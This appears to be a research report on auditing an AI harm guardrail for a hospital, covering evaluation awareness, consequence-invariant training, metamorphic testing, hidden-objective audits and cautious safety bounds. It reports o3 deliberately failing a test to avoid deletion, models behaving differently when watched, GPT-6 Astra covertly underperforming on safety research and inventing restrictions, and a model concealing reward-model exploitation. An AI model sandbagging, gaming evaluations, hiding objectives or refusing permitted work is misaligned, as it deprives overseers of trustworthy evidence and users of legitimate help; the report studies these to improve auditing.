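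Other results connect recognition with behaviour. OpenAI notes that o3's remarks about being tested causally influenced how often it misbehaved. When Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, worked with OpenAI on training models not to take covert actions, explicit reasoning about being evaluated rose from 0.9% to 5.5% of samples for o4-mini and from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3. Misbehaviour fell, but Apollo warned that part of the fall might come from this awareness. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test in which o3 found a note that high-scoring models would be deleted, worked out the right answers and then deliberately failed. The model responded to the announced consequences of a high score, so it didn't need to distinguish a test from real use.

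These figures count only what models write down. In a scenario about falsifying logs, between the end of reinforcement learning and the released model, the share of o3's samples with reasoning about oversight or reward fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight or reward.

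Newer models show more signs of evaluation awareness. According to the newsletter Transformer, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it writes down less of its reasoning. Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra early and concluded that Apollo's tests had lost much of their value. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card (the safety report published with a model), which found still more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra.

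The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, found that some models can distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). The report warns that this is making testing before release harder (Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*, 2026).

Most of these tests give a model a reason to cheat or lie on its own behalf. A guardrail instead judges the effects of somebody else's action, and the hospital cannot tell from any of these figures how often a guardrail's judgements change when it detects an audit.

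#### The same task under two descriptions

A model's performance can also depend on how a task is described, whether or not it recognises a test. In November 2026, OpenAI reported such a case in GPT-6 Astra and called it covert underperformance. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* describes how researchers prepared pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content, changing only the names, comments and documentation. One version looked like safety research and the other like research to make AI more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking list in the safety version and 16% in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

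| Runs counted | Gap in completed items |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 points |
| Leaving out open refusals | 5 points |
| Also leaving out stated decisions to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also leaving out any stated ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

OpenAI found no sign that the model was trying to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research, and it considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Consistent with this, an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. The last row of the table is weaker support than it looks, because runs with a stated doubt may differ from the rest in other ways, and removing them could shrink the gap even if the doubts didn't cause it. In most of the original incidents, the model's reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour, according to passages from the report quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6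 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

This could affect a guardrail even if nobody suspects it of deliberately answering tests differently. Suppose the live instructions introduce the guardrail as a safety monitor, while the audit probes only ask whether a patient came to harm. A model that behaves like Astra might do worse at the live task than in the audit, and the audit record would not show the difference.

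### Training that never rewards effects

Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, traces misbehaviour in current systems to two parts of their training. Language models first learn to imitate text written by people who had goals, and reinforcement learning then rewards them for results or approval. LawZero designed the Scientist AI to avoid both. It deals with imitation by separating claims from facts.

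For the second problem, Bengio and colleagues require *consequence-invariant training*. Training may not reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what happens, or might happen, when people use its answers. The Predictor can still learn to predict consequences. If it gives a late diagnosis a probability of 1% and the posterior gives 10%, training may correct it. But the developers may not prefer one version because fewer patients died at the hospital that used it. They can only add those deaths as ordinary observations to the data for a later training run.

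They also state the requirement mathematically. If a way of shuffling future events leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, training must treat a Predictor and its shuffled counterpart alike. In one example, a number moves up or down at random, and published forecasts influence the odds. Swapping up and down is a permitted shuffle. A Predictor that respects this symmetry can't steer the number towards 7 from every side, because it would have to steer just as hard towards −7. It could still steer towards 0, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged.

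Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this property is hard to test or certify from a system's answers, and they leave open exactly how it relates to the informal rule. The informal rule, at least, is about the training procedure, so an auditor with access to the code could look directly for a forbidden reward.

If the developers follow the rule, no reward favours a Predictor that answers well in audits and differently afterwards. The Predictor also keeps no memory between queries, which makes a plan spanning many queries harder to carry out. However, a single query can contain signs that it is a test.

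### How likely a dangerous Predictor is

Training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. Both probabilities of H come from the posterior. One of their examples of a dangerous Predictor is a system that behaves safely during monitored evaluations and differently in use.

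With unlimited computing power, the Predictor would match the posterior and be as safe as the posterior is. The safety bound is about the imperfect Predictors that training produces before then. It sorts them into narrow bands by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior's. Write D for the set of dangerous Predictors, B for a band, ν₀ for the distribution of Predictors at the random start of training, and νₜ for the distribution after t steps. The bound uses two quantities:

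- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band at the start.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band.

In symbols,

$$R_{\text{shell}} = \sup_B \nu_0(D \mid B), \qquad \nu_t(D \mid B) \le C_{\text{bad}}\,\nu_0(D \mid B) \ \text{ for every } B \text{ and } t.$$

The proof adds up the chance of a dangerous Predictor over the bands:

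$$\nu_t(D) = \sum_B \nu_t(D \mid B)\,\nu_t(B) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}} \sum_B \nu_t(B) = C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

The last step works because every Predictor falls in exactly one band, so the probabilities of the bands sum to one. Suppose that at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band at the start, and that training makes that share at most 1,000 times larger. The chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is then at most one in a million. If training can make the share a billion times larger, the bound is 1, which is true of any probability.

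The conclusion therefore depends on whether the two quantities are small. For C_bad, Bengio and colleagues argue that nothing in consequence-invariant training steers it towards dangerous Predictors. Training could still concentrate on them if something it responds to, such as the shape of the loss around a Predictor, happened to correlate with danger.

For R_shell, they argue that a serious harm requires many coordinated errors, like the 10,000 in the mental-health chatbot example. The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ in that example depends on the errors being independent, but R_shell is the actual share of Predictors that make the whole pattern of errors, whether or not the errors are independent.

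An appendix replaces the assumption of independent errors with a geometric model. It treats a Predictor's disagreement with the posterior as an arrow of fixed length that points in a random direction, with one dimension for each query. Suppose there are a million dimensions and 10,000 of them are relevant to H. On average, 1% of the arrow's squared length lies in those 10,000. If H requires 2%, the share of dangerous Predictors is below 10⁻⁸⁵⁰ according to the formula.

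This estimate is just as sensitive to its assumption. Bengio and colleagues warn that it can collapse if the errors that matter lie along directions in which Predictors can vary a lot with little effect on the loss. A misreading of "harm" could be such a direction, because one change in the concept alters thousands of answers together. In the Llama model, one learned rule changed the behaviour on every request, so the changes did not have to arise independently. This illustrates how Predictors' errors could be connected, but it is not evidence that a model would learn such a switch if training did not reward it.

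### Trying to refute the bound

Bengio and colleagues say that neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice. To test the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, they suggest starting many training runs from independent random networks, grouping the resulting Predictors by loss, and searching each narrow band for dangerous ones, especially the bands where training tends to end up. Finding many in one band would refute the claim that R_shell is small there, although finding none would not certify it.

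A search that finds no dangerous Predictor still has some value. If 1,000 complete training runs produced none, the rule of three would put the chance of getting one from the next run below about 0.3%. This would bound the chance directly, without requiring R_shell or C_bad. But the searchers would have to complete all 1,000 runs and be able to recognise a dangerous Predictor. If some Predictors behaved well only during the search, the searchers would face the same problem as the auditors.

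R_shell is harder to measure because it describes networks before training. Hardly any random network has a loss as low as a trained one, so researchers can't collect a sample just by generating networks at random. Bengio and colleagues point to sampling methods from statistical physics that can reach such rare cases. For C_bad, they propose comparing Predictors with similar losses, and they would treat it as a bad sign if anything visible to the training procedure strongly predicted which of them belong to a stand-in for the dangerous set.

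The bound also leaves out much of what worries the hospital. The argument for rarity applies to harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. For the hospital's H, however, one wrongly approved overdose is enough, and Predictors that make one such mistake need not be rare. The theorem is about a coordinated pattern, so it also doesn't cover an isolated misreading, such as ignoring late diagnosis for one type of tumour.

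The definition of "dangerous" creates another gap, because it relies on the posterior's own probability of H. If bad labels have produced a posterior in which "harm" means recorded harm, a Predictor that allows unrecorded deaths doesn't count as dangerous. The hospital would then have the wrong guardrail even if the theorem were correct and both quantities were tiny.

A model could also contain knowledge that never appears as a sentence. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden process with aims of its own would either show up in the Predictor's explanations or have to produce a sustained pattern of errors, which the bound covers. The second half of this reply depends on how strong the case is for a small R_shell. Evidence from inside the network might help. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) calls for access to models' internals because evaluation awareness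 increasingly affects tests that look only at behaviour.

### How far evidence from language models carries over

Bengio and colleagues don't start the Scientist AI's Predictor from a pretrained language model, so results about o3 or Astra are not results about the Scientist AI. Some of those results fit LawZero's diagnosis. During reinforcement learning, o3's remarks about being tested became more common, and Astra's gap between safety and capabilities research grew from almost nothing to six points. The Predictor would have no reinforcement learning stage.

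But neither result shows that reinforcement learning was the cause. IT之家 reports that one set of fine-tuning examples also made Astra more likely to invent restrictions and stop work for safety reasons, and OpenAI could not say what caused the gap.

A Predictor could probably recognise tests too, since a system that predicts the world well should be able to work out that a batch of orders with coded names came from auditors. Even an honest Predictor would sometimes be right to answer differently in an audit. If nobody will carry out the orders, nobody will come to harm from them, so the accurate answer to a carelessly worded probe is "no harm". The auditors would have to ask what would happen if the hospital did carry out the order. A Predictor that is close to the posterior should then give the same answer in the audit and in use.

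Fragile dependence could also carry over, because it can arise without any reward for effects. A network may be worse at finding an overdose in a long log than in a short description. Bengio and colleagues require training to give a minimum weight to the kind of question used in the guardrail. This should reduce such errors, but the size of the reduction has to be measured on a working system.

These reasons to discount the evidence don't apply if the hospital's first guardrail is a language model fine-tuned for the job, as in the 2025 plan. Bengio and colleagues suggest experiments that start from such a model and compare its safety and accuracy with those of the original. These experiments could be informative, but the argument for a small R_shell begins with random networks. A pretrained model has already learned to imitate people, and may also have had the kind of reinforcement learning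 that the Scientist AI design excludes.

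## What consistency checks and internal evidence add

The audits described so far mark each answer separately against an answer key. Auditors can also compare a model's answers with one another, search for its mistakes, or examine its internal workings. Any of these methods might reveal a misreading of "harm" that went undetected in thousands of marked answers.

### Relations between answers

Metamorphic testing checks whether a program's answers change, or stay the same, as they should when the tester changes the question. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed it in *Metamorphic Testing* for programs whose answers are hard to check. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, nobody can easily tell whether a reported distance of 34 is the shortest. But if every road runs both ways, the distance from c to a must equal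 the distance from a to c. If the program gives two different numbers, at least one is wrong.

A metamorphic relation has the form

$$R_{\text{in}}(x_1, x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; R_{\text{out}}(f(x_1), f(x_2)),$$

where f is the program. For the hospital, f could be the guardrail's estimate of harm, x₁ a medication order and x₂ the same order with the patient's surname changed. The two estimates should then be equal. Once the auditors have written this relation, a computer can apply it to a million old orders without a clinician working out a single answer. It even works on disputed cases. The auditors don't have to decide whether overcharging a millionaire harms him to require the same answer in English and French.

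Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 such relations in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* and used 36 of them to test GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, in about 560,000 runs. On average, the models violated a relation in 18% of tests. In one case, GPT-4 gave the right answer, then changed it when the researchers paraphrased the question. It would have passed a test that checked only its answer to the first wording. Overall, though, labelled answers caught more faults than the relations did.

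These models are old, and newer ones may well be more consistent, but false alarms are likely to persist because many come from the ambiguity of language. Terragni (2026) reports in *From Untestable to Testable* that only about 62% of 937 violations checked by hand were real faults. In other cases, a paraphrase had changed the meaning, or two different answers were both acceptable. The hospital would therefore still need clinicians to review the violations.

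### The checks LawZero proposes

The paired questions that Bengio and colleagues recommend, called minimal pairs, test relations of this kind. Their list of checks could look like this in the hospital:

| Check | Statements | What the probabilities should do |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase and translation | "She came to harm", in English and in French | Be equal |
| Entailment | "The overdose killed her" and "She came to harm" | Be at least as high for the second as for the first |
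| Contradiction | "She came to harm" and "She did not come to harm" | Add up to 1 |
| Fact against claim | "He tolerated the drug" and "The nurse wrote that he tolerated the drug" | Fall only for the first if the nurse turns out to have copied an old note |
| Transfer between domains | "She is in pain" and "She says she is in pain", about an unconscious patient after her sedation wears off too early in surgery | Be able to differ widely |

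The last check covers things that the training data record mostly through people's claims. A monitor measures blood pressure directly, but records of pain come mainly from what patients and nurses say. The auditors want to know whether the model still treats "she is in pain" as a statement about the patient rather than about what someone said.

A minimal pair can also test whether consent matters to the model:

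- "The agent added a sterilisation to a woman's caesarean. She had requested it in writing. Did she come to harm because of the action?"
- "The agent added a sterilisation to a woman's caesarean. She had refused it in writing. Did she come to harm because of the action?"

On the intended reading, the probability of harm is low for the first question and close to 1 for the second. A model that counts only surgical complications gives the same low figure for both. The second question alone would be a weaker test, because a model that ignores consent but greatly overestimates the risks of surgery would pass it. Both questions describe the same surgery, so that error would raise both answers. The model might still be reacting to the word "refused", so the auditors should add a version in which the woman requested the sterilisation and refused breakfast.

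The auditors can use a counterfactual query to separate actual harm from recorded harm: "A patient received ten times the prescribed dose, his kidneys failed, and a nurse filed an incident report. Suppose someone had stopped her from filing it. Would he have come to harm?" Stopping the report would not have prevented the kidney failure, so the model's probability of harm should stay near 1. If the model treats "harm" as recorded harm, that probability should drop sharply.

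The auditors have to ask the model to suppose that the report was stopped. If they just show it a log with no report, an accurate model may lower its estimate, because a missing report is some evidence that nothing went wrong.

### A wrong reading can be consistent

Suppose a model takes "harm" to mean harm recorded in the incident database, and understands "injured" and "killed" in the same way. It can pass every check in the table. An English sentence about harm and its French translation refer to the same database entry, so the model gives them the same probability. Either the entry exists or it doesn't, so the probabilities of harm and no harm add up to 1. A recorded death is also a recorded harm. A nurse can write something in her notes that never reaches the database, so the model can distinguish her claims from what it takes to be the facts.

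The rules of probability apply to any definite event, whichever event the word "harm" picks out, so a model can follow them while using the wrong definition of harm. Similarly, a clock that is an hour behind still measures intervals correctly. *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) describes metamorphic relations as necessary properties of the program, which means a correct program must satisfy them but an incorrect one may too.

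The counterfactual query about the stopped report exposes this model. LawZero's check of facts against claims would also expose it if the auditors chose the right claim, "The incident database says that he came to harm", and asked about a case that never reached the database. The model must give that claim the same probability as "He came to harm", because it treats the two as equivalent. But the hospital also has charts, letters, nurses' notes and insurance forms, and the auditors have little reason to single out the database unless they already suspect that the model equates harm with what the database records.

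Chen and colleagues designed their follow-up tests in much this way. They assumed the program still had a bug even though its output looked right, asked what the bug might be, and wrote a new test for it.

A relation can still catch more rivals than a single probe. Suppose a patient on five medicines takes an overdose, and the auditors vary the case by adding harmless vitamin tablets to his list one at a time until he is on twenty. The overdose harms him in every version. A model that reads "harm" as quarm changes its answer at the thirteenth medicine, and the same test catches a model whose threshold is fourteen or nineteen. The auditors have to suspect that the number of medicines matters, but they don't have to guess the threshold.

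### Searching for mistakes

In an adversarial search, people or AI systems use the model's earlier answers to choose the next question. This can find rare faults much faster than random sampling. If a guardrail misjudges one order in 10,000, an audit of 3,000 random orders has only about a 26% chance of including one it misjudges. A searcher who notices that the guardrail's estimates dip slightly whenever an incident report is late might find a serious failure in a few dozen questions.

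A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The searchers didn't draw their questions at random, so the rule of three doesn't apply. After 3,000 failed attempts, the model may be very reliable, or the searchers may have looked in the wrong places. To estimate a probability from a failed search, the hospital needs to know how often these searchers find planted faults, and has to assume that accidental faults are about as easy to find.

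Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model in parallel. The agent found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models, although a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced. With only ten behaviours tested, its true success rate could be from about 35% to 93%.

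*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that if a guardrail detects that a search for failures is a test, finding none is no longer strong evidence of robustness. Santos-Grueiro concludes from his theorem that auditors would need information beyond the model's inputs and outputs.

### What access to the inside can show

Auditors may get access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its activations (the intermediate values it computes for a particular input), or its training data. Two models can give the same answers to every probe and still differ in all three.

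The training data may be the easiest evidence to use. If the auditors discover that every "harm" label came from the incident database, they know which rival interpretation of "harm" to test for.

Activations might help with judged harm, which questions alone can hardly expose. In the example of the agent that plans to use the cheap drug that damages kidneys unnoticed, the auditors could train a small classifier to recognise kidney damage from the model's activations. Such a classifier is usually called a probe, but this report calls it a *detector* to avoid confusion. The training data would come from patients whose blood tests settled whether their kidneys were damaged. If the detector then gives the agent's plan a high score while the guardrail puts the probability of harm near zero, the model probably predicts the damage but doesn't count it as harm.

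The Scientist AI would offer some of this evidence in words. When it answers by averaging over explanations, it can return the statements it relied on, and Bengio and colleagues suggest inspecting samples of them. If it returned "The drug damages the kidneys" alongside a low probability of harm, that would be a strong clue that it misunderstands harm. When the network answers directly, it returns no such statements.

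Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much access to a model's internals can add when its answers carry no information. They simulated a developer who sometimes replaces a model's response to a query with its response to a different input, as a dishonest supplier could do with the hospital's probes. A detector that saw only the yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50, or chance, however many queries it had. On average, letting it see the model's raw score added 0.08, and letting it see the hidden layers added about another 0.11. The models were tiny classifiers with five inputs, so the gains may differ in size for a guardrail.

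### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had four teams audit a language model with a planted objective. The language model exploited flaws in the reward model, a program that scores answers during training. For example, it put chocolate into recipes where chocolate didn't belong. It also concealed that it was exploiting these flaws.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues add that a team with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed. This fits the idea that access matters, but it is one game with one restricted team. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would still be a one-in-four chance that the restricted team was the one that failed.

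Anthropic later gave AI agents the same task, which they could repeat many times. A single agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search over the training data succeeded 13% of the time, and a system that combined the findings of many agents succeeded 42% of the time. Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the data search were key to success. The company had also used this task while developing the agents, so they may succeed less often on other models.

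Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B. After they trained it to conceal its objective, it almost never revealed it, even to an automated questioner that had been told what it was. They broke the model's activations into simpler patterns, called features, and found one that became active when the model exploited the flaws, both by adding a film recommendation and by writing needless decimal places. These odd habits therefore seemed to share a mechanism. But in the original Llama the same feature responded mainly to technical content such as chemistry, and the researchers were unsure whether it would have led an auditor to the objective.

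### Newer benchmarks

AuditBench tests auditing tools on many more models. It contains 56, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that the model doesn't disclose when asked. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates a model and makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit counts as a success if any guess is right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
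| A helper that writes many plain-text openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that gets the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Shifting the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that worked through prompts performed best. The five tools that used the models' internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit. On models with the stronger kind of training against confession, the agent's success rate was almost four percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone.

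This doesn't contradict the result of the earlier game, because none of the AuditBench tools searched the training data and Haiku often failed to use the evidence it had. In one case, the hidden behaviour was to write code that only handles the test cases. The features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but Haiku kept asking generic coding questions.

In another case, a model's internals led the agent to a hypothesis it would probably have missed. The model was hostile to AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the agent worked this out in one of 16 runs. When it could see features about AI governance, it started asking about policy and succeeded in eight. The hospital's auditors need this kind of help, since their main difficulty is thinking of the rival reading. Two of the prompting helpers did better, succeeding in 15 runs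 each.

An investigation that finds nothing wrong should reassure the hospital more if its guardrail resembles the easier of these models. Suppose the hospital initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the guardrail misreads "harm", and that investigators never raise false alarms. On the easiest group of models, the best tool found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs, so a clean result would cut that chance to about 1.5%. On the hardest group, the average across tools was 22.2%, so a clean result would leave the chance at about 8%. Even 22.2% may be too high, because the agent knew that there was something to find, but a newer model than Haiku might do much better.

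### Detectors need testing too

Auditors can check an internal detector only on cases whose answers they know. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors on lies that four language models had been instructed to tell. With all the data and full access, the detectors scored 0.99 on new lies of that kind but averaged only 0.67 on other kinds. For one kind, the scores on two of the models fell to chance. Giving the detectors more examples of the original lies usually made them slightly worse at recognising other kinds.

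The kidney detector would have the same problem. The auditors would train it on patients whose blood was tested, then use it on patients whose blood nobody tests. If it gave the agent's plan a low score, they couldn't tell whether the model had failed to predict the damage or the detector had missed the prediction.

*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* recommends training similar detectors to tell tests from live use. If a detector can do this better than chance from the activations behind a decision, those activations contain information about whether the model is being tested, though the model may not use it.

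Likewise, the network may contain a concept of harm without using it in the guardrail's estimate. The auditors could suppress the concept's representation and see whether the estimate changes. This would be better evidence, but only about the orders they try. Such interventions can also mislead. In AuditBench, models whose activations the researchers had shifted towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have.

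To issue a certificate, the auditors would have to show that the estimate follows actual harm on orders they haven't tried, including those where an injury leaves no record. Proving this from the weights would give them the limit on possible readings that a complete finite test requires. Nobody has given such a proof for a large language model's concept of harm.

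## The error that remains after a pass, and how a guardrail can allow for it

Even after a clean audit with 3,000 fresh and secret probes, what the guardrail forbids may still differ from what people meant to forbid. This remaining mismatch is the residual specification error. It doesn't include mispredictions of what an action will lead to. It has four parts:

- **Wording gap:** H leaves out something people care about, such as patients at other hospitals.
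- **Misreadings in sampled kinds of situation:** the guardrail misapplies "harm" in situations that the auditors' sampling could have drawn.
- **Misreadings in unsampled kinds:** it misapplies "harm" in situations that the sampling could not have drawn, such as orders for a drug approved after the audit.
- **Differences in use:** it judges a live order differently from how it would judge the same order in an audit.

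A clean audit bounds misreadings only in the kinds of situation the auditors sampled from. The bound includes rare situations that they could have drawn but happened to miss, and it covers each in proportion to how often it occurs.

Write w for the share of live decisions that the wording gap makes wrong, u for the share that come from unsampled kinds, and d for the share in which the guardrail answers differently in use. With n clean probes and the factor k for a changed mix of cases, the share of wrong decisions r satisfies, with 95% confidence,

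$$r \;\le\; w + k\,\frac{3}{n} + u + d.$$

The formula assumes the worst about unsampled kinds, namely that the guardrail gets all of them wrong.

### A budget with blanks

Suppose a guardrail makes a million decisions a day for many hospitals. Suppose also that k is 5, because the agent now works mainly on geriatric wards, and that 1% of orders involve drugs approved since the audit, according to pharmacy records.

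| Part of the error | Wrong decisions a day |
|---|---|
| Wording gap | no number |
| Misreadings in sampled kinds | up to 5,000 |
| Misreadings about newly approved drugs | up to 10,000 |
| Misreadings in new kinds that nobody has noticed | no number |
| Differences in use | no number |

The two numbers add up to 15,000, or 1.5%, but the guardrail's total error could be higher because three rows are blank. Ten times as many clean probes would cut the 5,000 to 500 without changing any other row.

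If the auditors grade the probes by what the hospital meant rather than by the literal wording of H, the sampling bound also covers errors caused by the gap between the two, at least in the kinds of situation that were sampled.

*AI Harness* (2026), which deals with certifying AI agents, requires an outside justification for each probability in such a sum, so the remaining blanks can't be filled with small guesses. A frequency from one finite experiment isn't enough either. A type of failure that the designers left out has no known probability until somebody supplies a model of how often it happens.

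### Keeping several readings

A guardrail can keep several readings of "harm" and act cautiously, so designers don't have to certify that it has the one correct reading. Bengio argued for this approach in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. He wants the AI to consider every interpretation of harm that is plausible given human culture, and to reject an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that it will cause major harm. He doesn't want people to label examples of harm, because a model could too easily overfit them.

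Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea in their 2024 paper by imagining a committee of wise people. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the correct member may lose. If it instead adopts the highest probability of harm that any member gives, the true probability can't be higher than that.

Suppose the agent wants to send a patient's psychiatric record to an outside company. Reading A counts only bodily injury as harm, and reading B also counts loss of privacy.

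| | Posterior probability | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reading A | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| Reading B | 0.05 | 0.9 |

The weighted average of the estimates is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.9, or about 0.046, so a guardrail that blocks at 0.05 allows the record if it uses the average. If it uses the highest estimate instead, which is 0.9, it blocks the record.

If the weights of 95% and 5% are right, the average of 4.6% is the right estimate, and the cautious rule amounts to a stricter threshold. The cautious rule is useful when the weights are wrong, because the action carries a 90% risk if the hospital meant B.

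### What the cautious bounds prove

A rule that blocked an action whenever any conceivable reading of "harm" applied to it would block everything, because every action is harmful under some reading. Bengio and colleagues therefore prove bounds for two ways of limiting which theories the rule considers. A theory here is an account of how the world works together with a way of assigning probabilities to harm, so it includes a reading of "harm".

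Their Proposition 3.3 multiplies each theory's posterior probability by its predicted probability of harm and selects the theory with the largest product. In the example, the product is 0.00095 for A and 0.045 for B, so the guardrail uses B's estimate of 0.9 and blocks the action. If B's posterior were below about 0.1%, A would have the larger product and the guardrail would allow the action.

The proposition states that, after enough data, the chosen theory's probability of harm is at least as high as the true theory's. Write τ* for the true theory, τ̃ for the chosen one, P for posterior probability and h for predicted probability of harm. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior, so

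$$P(\tau^*)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; P(\tilde\tau)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; P(\tau^*)\,h(\tau^*).$$

The second inequality holds because τ̃ has the largest product. Dividing by P(τ*) gives the result.

This proof works only if the samples are independent and come from a fixed process, and if the theories predict different data. The paper doesn't say how much data is enough.

Proposition 4.5 drops these requirements. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. (This α has nothing to do with the log-odds threshold for Δ.) The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm in this candidate set. If

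$$\alpha < \delta \times P_0(\tau^*),$$

where P₀(τ*) is the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true probability of harm never exceeds the guardrail's figure, at any time or for any action.

Suppose B belongs to the true theory, which has a prior of 0.05, and the hospital accepts a 10% chance that the guarantee fails. Then α must be below 0.005, because data from the true process seldom lower the true theory's posterior far below its prior. The chance that the posterior ever falls below a tenth of the prior is at most 10%. Otherwise it stays at 0.005 or above, which is enough to keep the theory in the set. With α at 0.1, the guardrail would drop B in the example above and send the record.

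A small α makes the set large, and any theory in the set can block an action. If the most probable theory has a posterior of 50%, the definition allows at most 139 theories in the set when α is 0.005, but nearly seven million when α is one in ten million.

The candidate set also helps with recorded harm, because while the recording system works, a small enough α very probably keeps both the actual-harm and recorded-harm theories in the set. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. If a recording fails and the false label enters the data, the data no longer come from the intended theory, and the guarantee no longer holds.

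### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails in a small game, a "bandit" with ten possible actions. Each action has ten yes-or-no features, and its average reward is the number of features it has that are on a hidden list. Random noise is added to each reward. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the game ends. The actions with the highest average reward are therefore the most dangerous, as when profit conflicts with safety. The agent starts with equal probability on all 1,024 possible lists and learns from its rewards over at most 25 turns.

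The researchers played 10,000 games with each of several guardrails. A "cheating" guardrail had access to the hidden list, another averaged over the posterior, and two used the propositions. If a guardrail blocked all ten actions, the game ended.

| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| Cheating | Almost no explosions with a strict limit on risk, many with a limit of 10% |
| Average over the posterior | No explosions with a strict limit, frequent ones with looser limits, and generally less reward than cheating |
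| Proposition 4.5, α near 1 | Few refusals, frequent explosions |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 0 | Almost every action refused, few explosions, little reward |
| Proposition 3.3 | About as cautious as Proposition 4.5 with a low α |

With middling values of α, the Proposition 4.5 guardrail behaved much like the average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward.

The true list has a prior of one in 1,024, so a formal guarantee with δ = 0.1 needs α below about 0.0001. An α that small is probably well within the range where the guardrail refuses almost everything, even with a loose limit on risk, because the guardrail so often overestimates the danger.

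Larger values of α can look safer than they are. Overall, the guardrail's risk estimate was at least as high as the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but this was due to its results on less dangerous actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk.

The game is also much easier than the hospital's problem. In the game, harm means a reward above a known number, so nobody can misread it. The true list has a positive prior by construction, and the researchers could calculate the posterior exactly. The experiment therefore tests caution about facts but not about the meaning of a word.

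### If the right reading isn't among the candidates

Both propositions require the true theory to have a positive prior probability, a condition called realizability. A clean audit doesn't establish realizability, because a model that lacks the intended reading entirely might give the same answers.

Bengio and colleagues describe a learner that watches tosses of a fair coin but considers only two theories, both false, such as that the coin lands heads 70% of the time or 30% of the time. Six more heads than tails make the learner over 99% sure of the 70% theory, and six more tails than heads make it equally sure of the other. Both will happen repeatedly with a fair coin, so the learner keeps switching between the theories and is often nearly certain of a false one.

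*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the 2024 paper, argues that checking realizability is the original safety problem in another form. People would already have to know that the system's picture of the world is adequate before they could know that some theory models the world correctly wherever harm is at stake. LessWrong automatically rejected the piece under its rule against AI-written text, but the argument still deserves an answer.

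The critique is partly right, but the condition is weaker than the critique suggests, because including the truth somewhere in a broad collection is easier than picking it out. Even if the condition fails, the highest estimate is still a valid upper bound for an action whenever any candidate is at least as pessimistic about that action as the truth, so the critique is wrong that the guarantee has no fallback. For example, if the hospital counts a loss of privacy as harm only when it does lasting damage, a candidate that counts every loss of privacy protects patients just as well.

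This fallback fails when every candidate omits the same kind of harm. Suppose the hospital would, on reflection, object to the phone calls in a dead son's voice, but comforting deception isn't a harm under any candidate. Then the maximum harm across the candidates is also low.

A more practical difficulty is missing from the critique: to choose α, designers need a number for the true theory's prior, or at least a lower limit on it. If the prior halves for every extra bit of description, a theory that takes 100 bits has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰, and a complete theory of the world would take far more bits. Bengio and colleagues list finding bounds that need only partial theories as one of their open problems.

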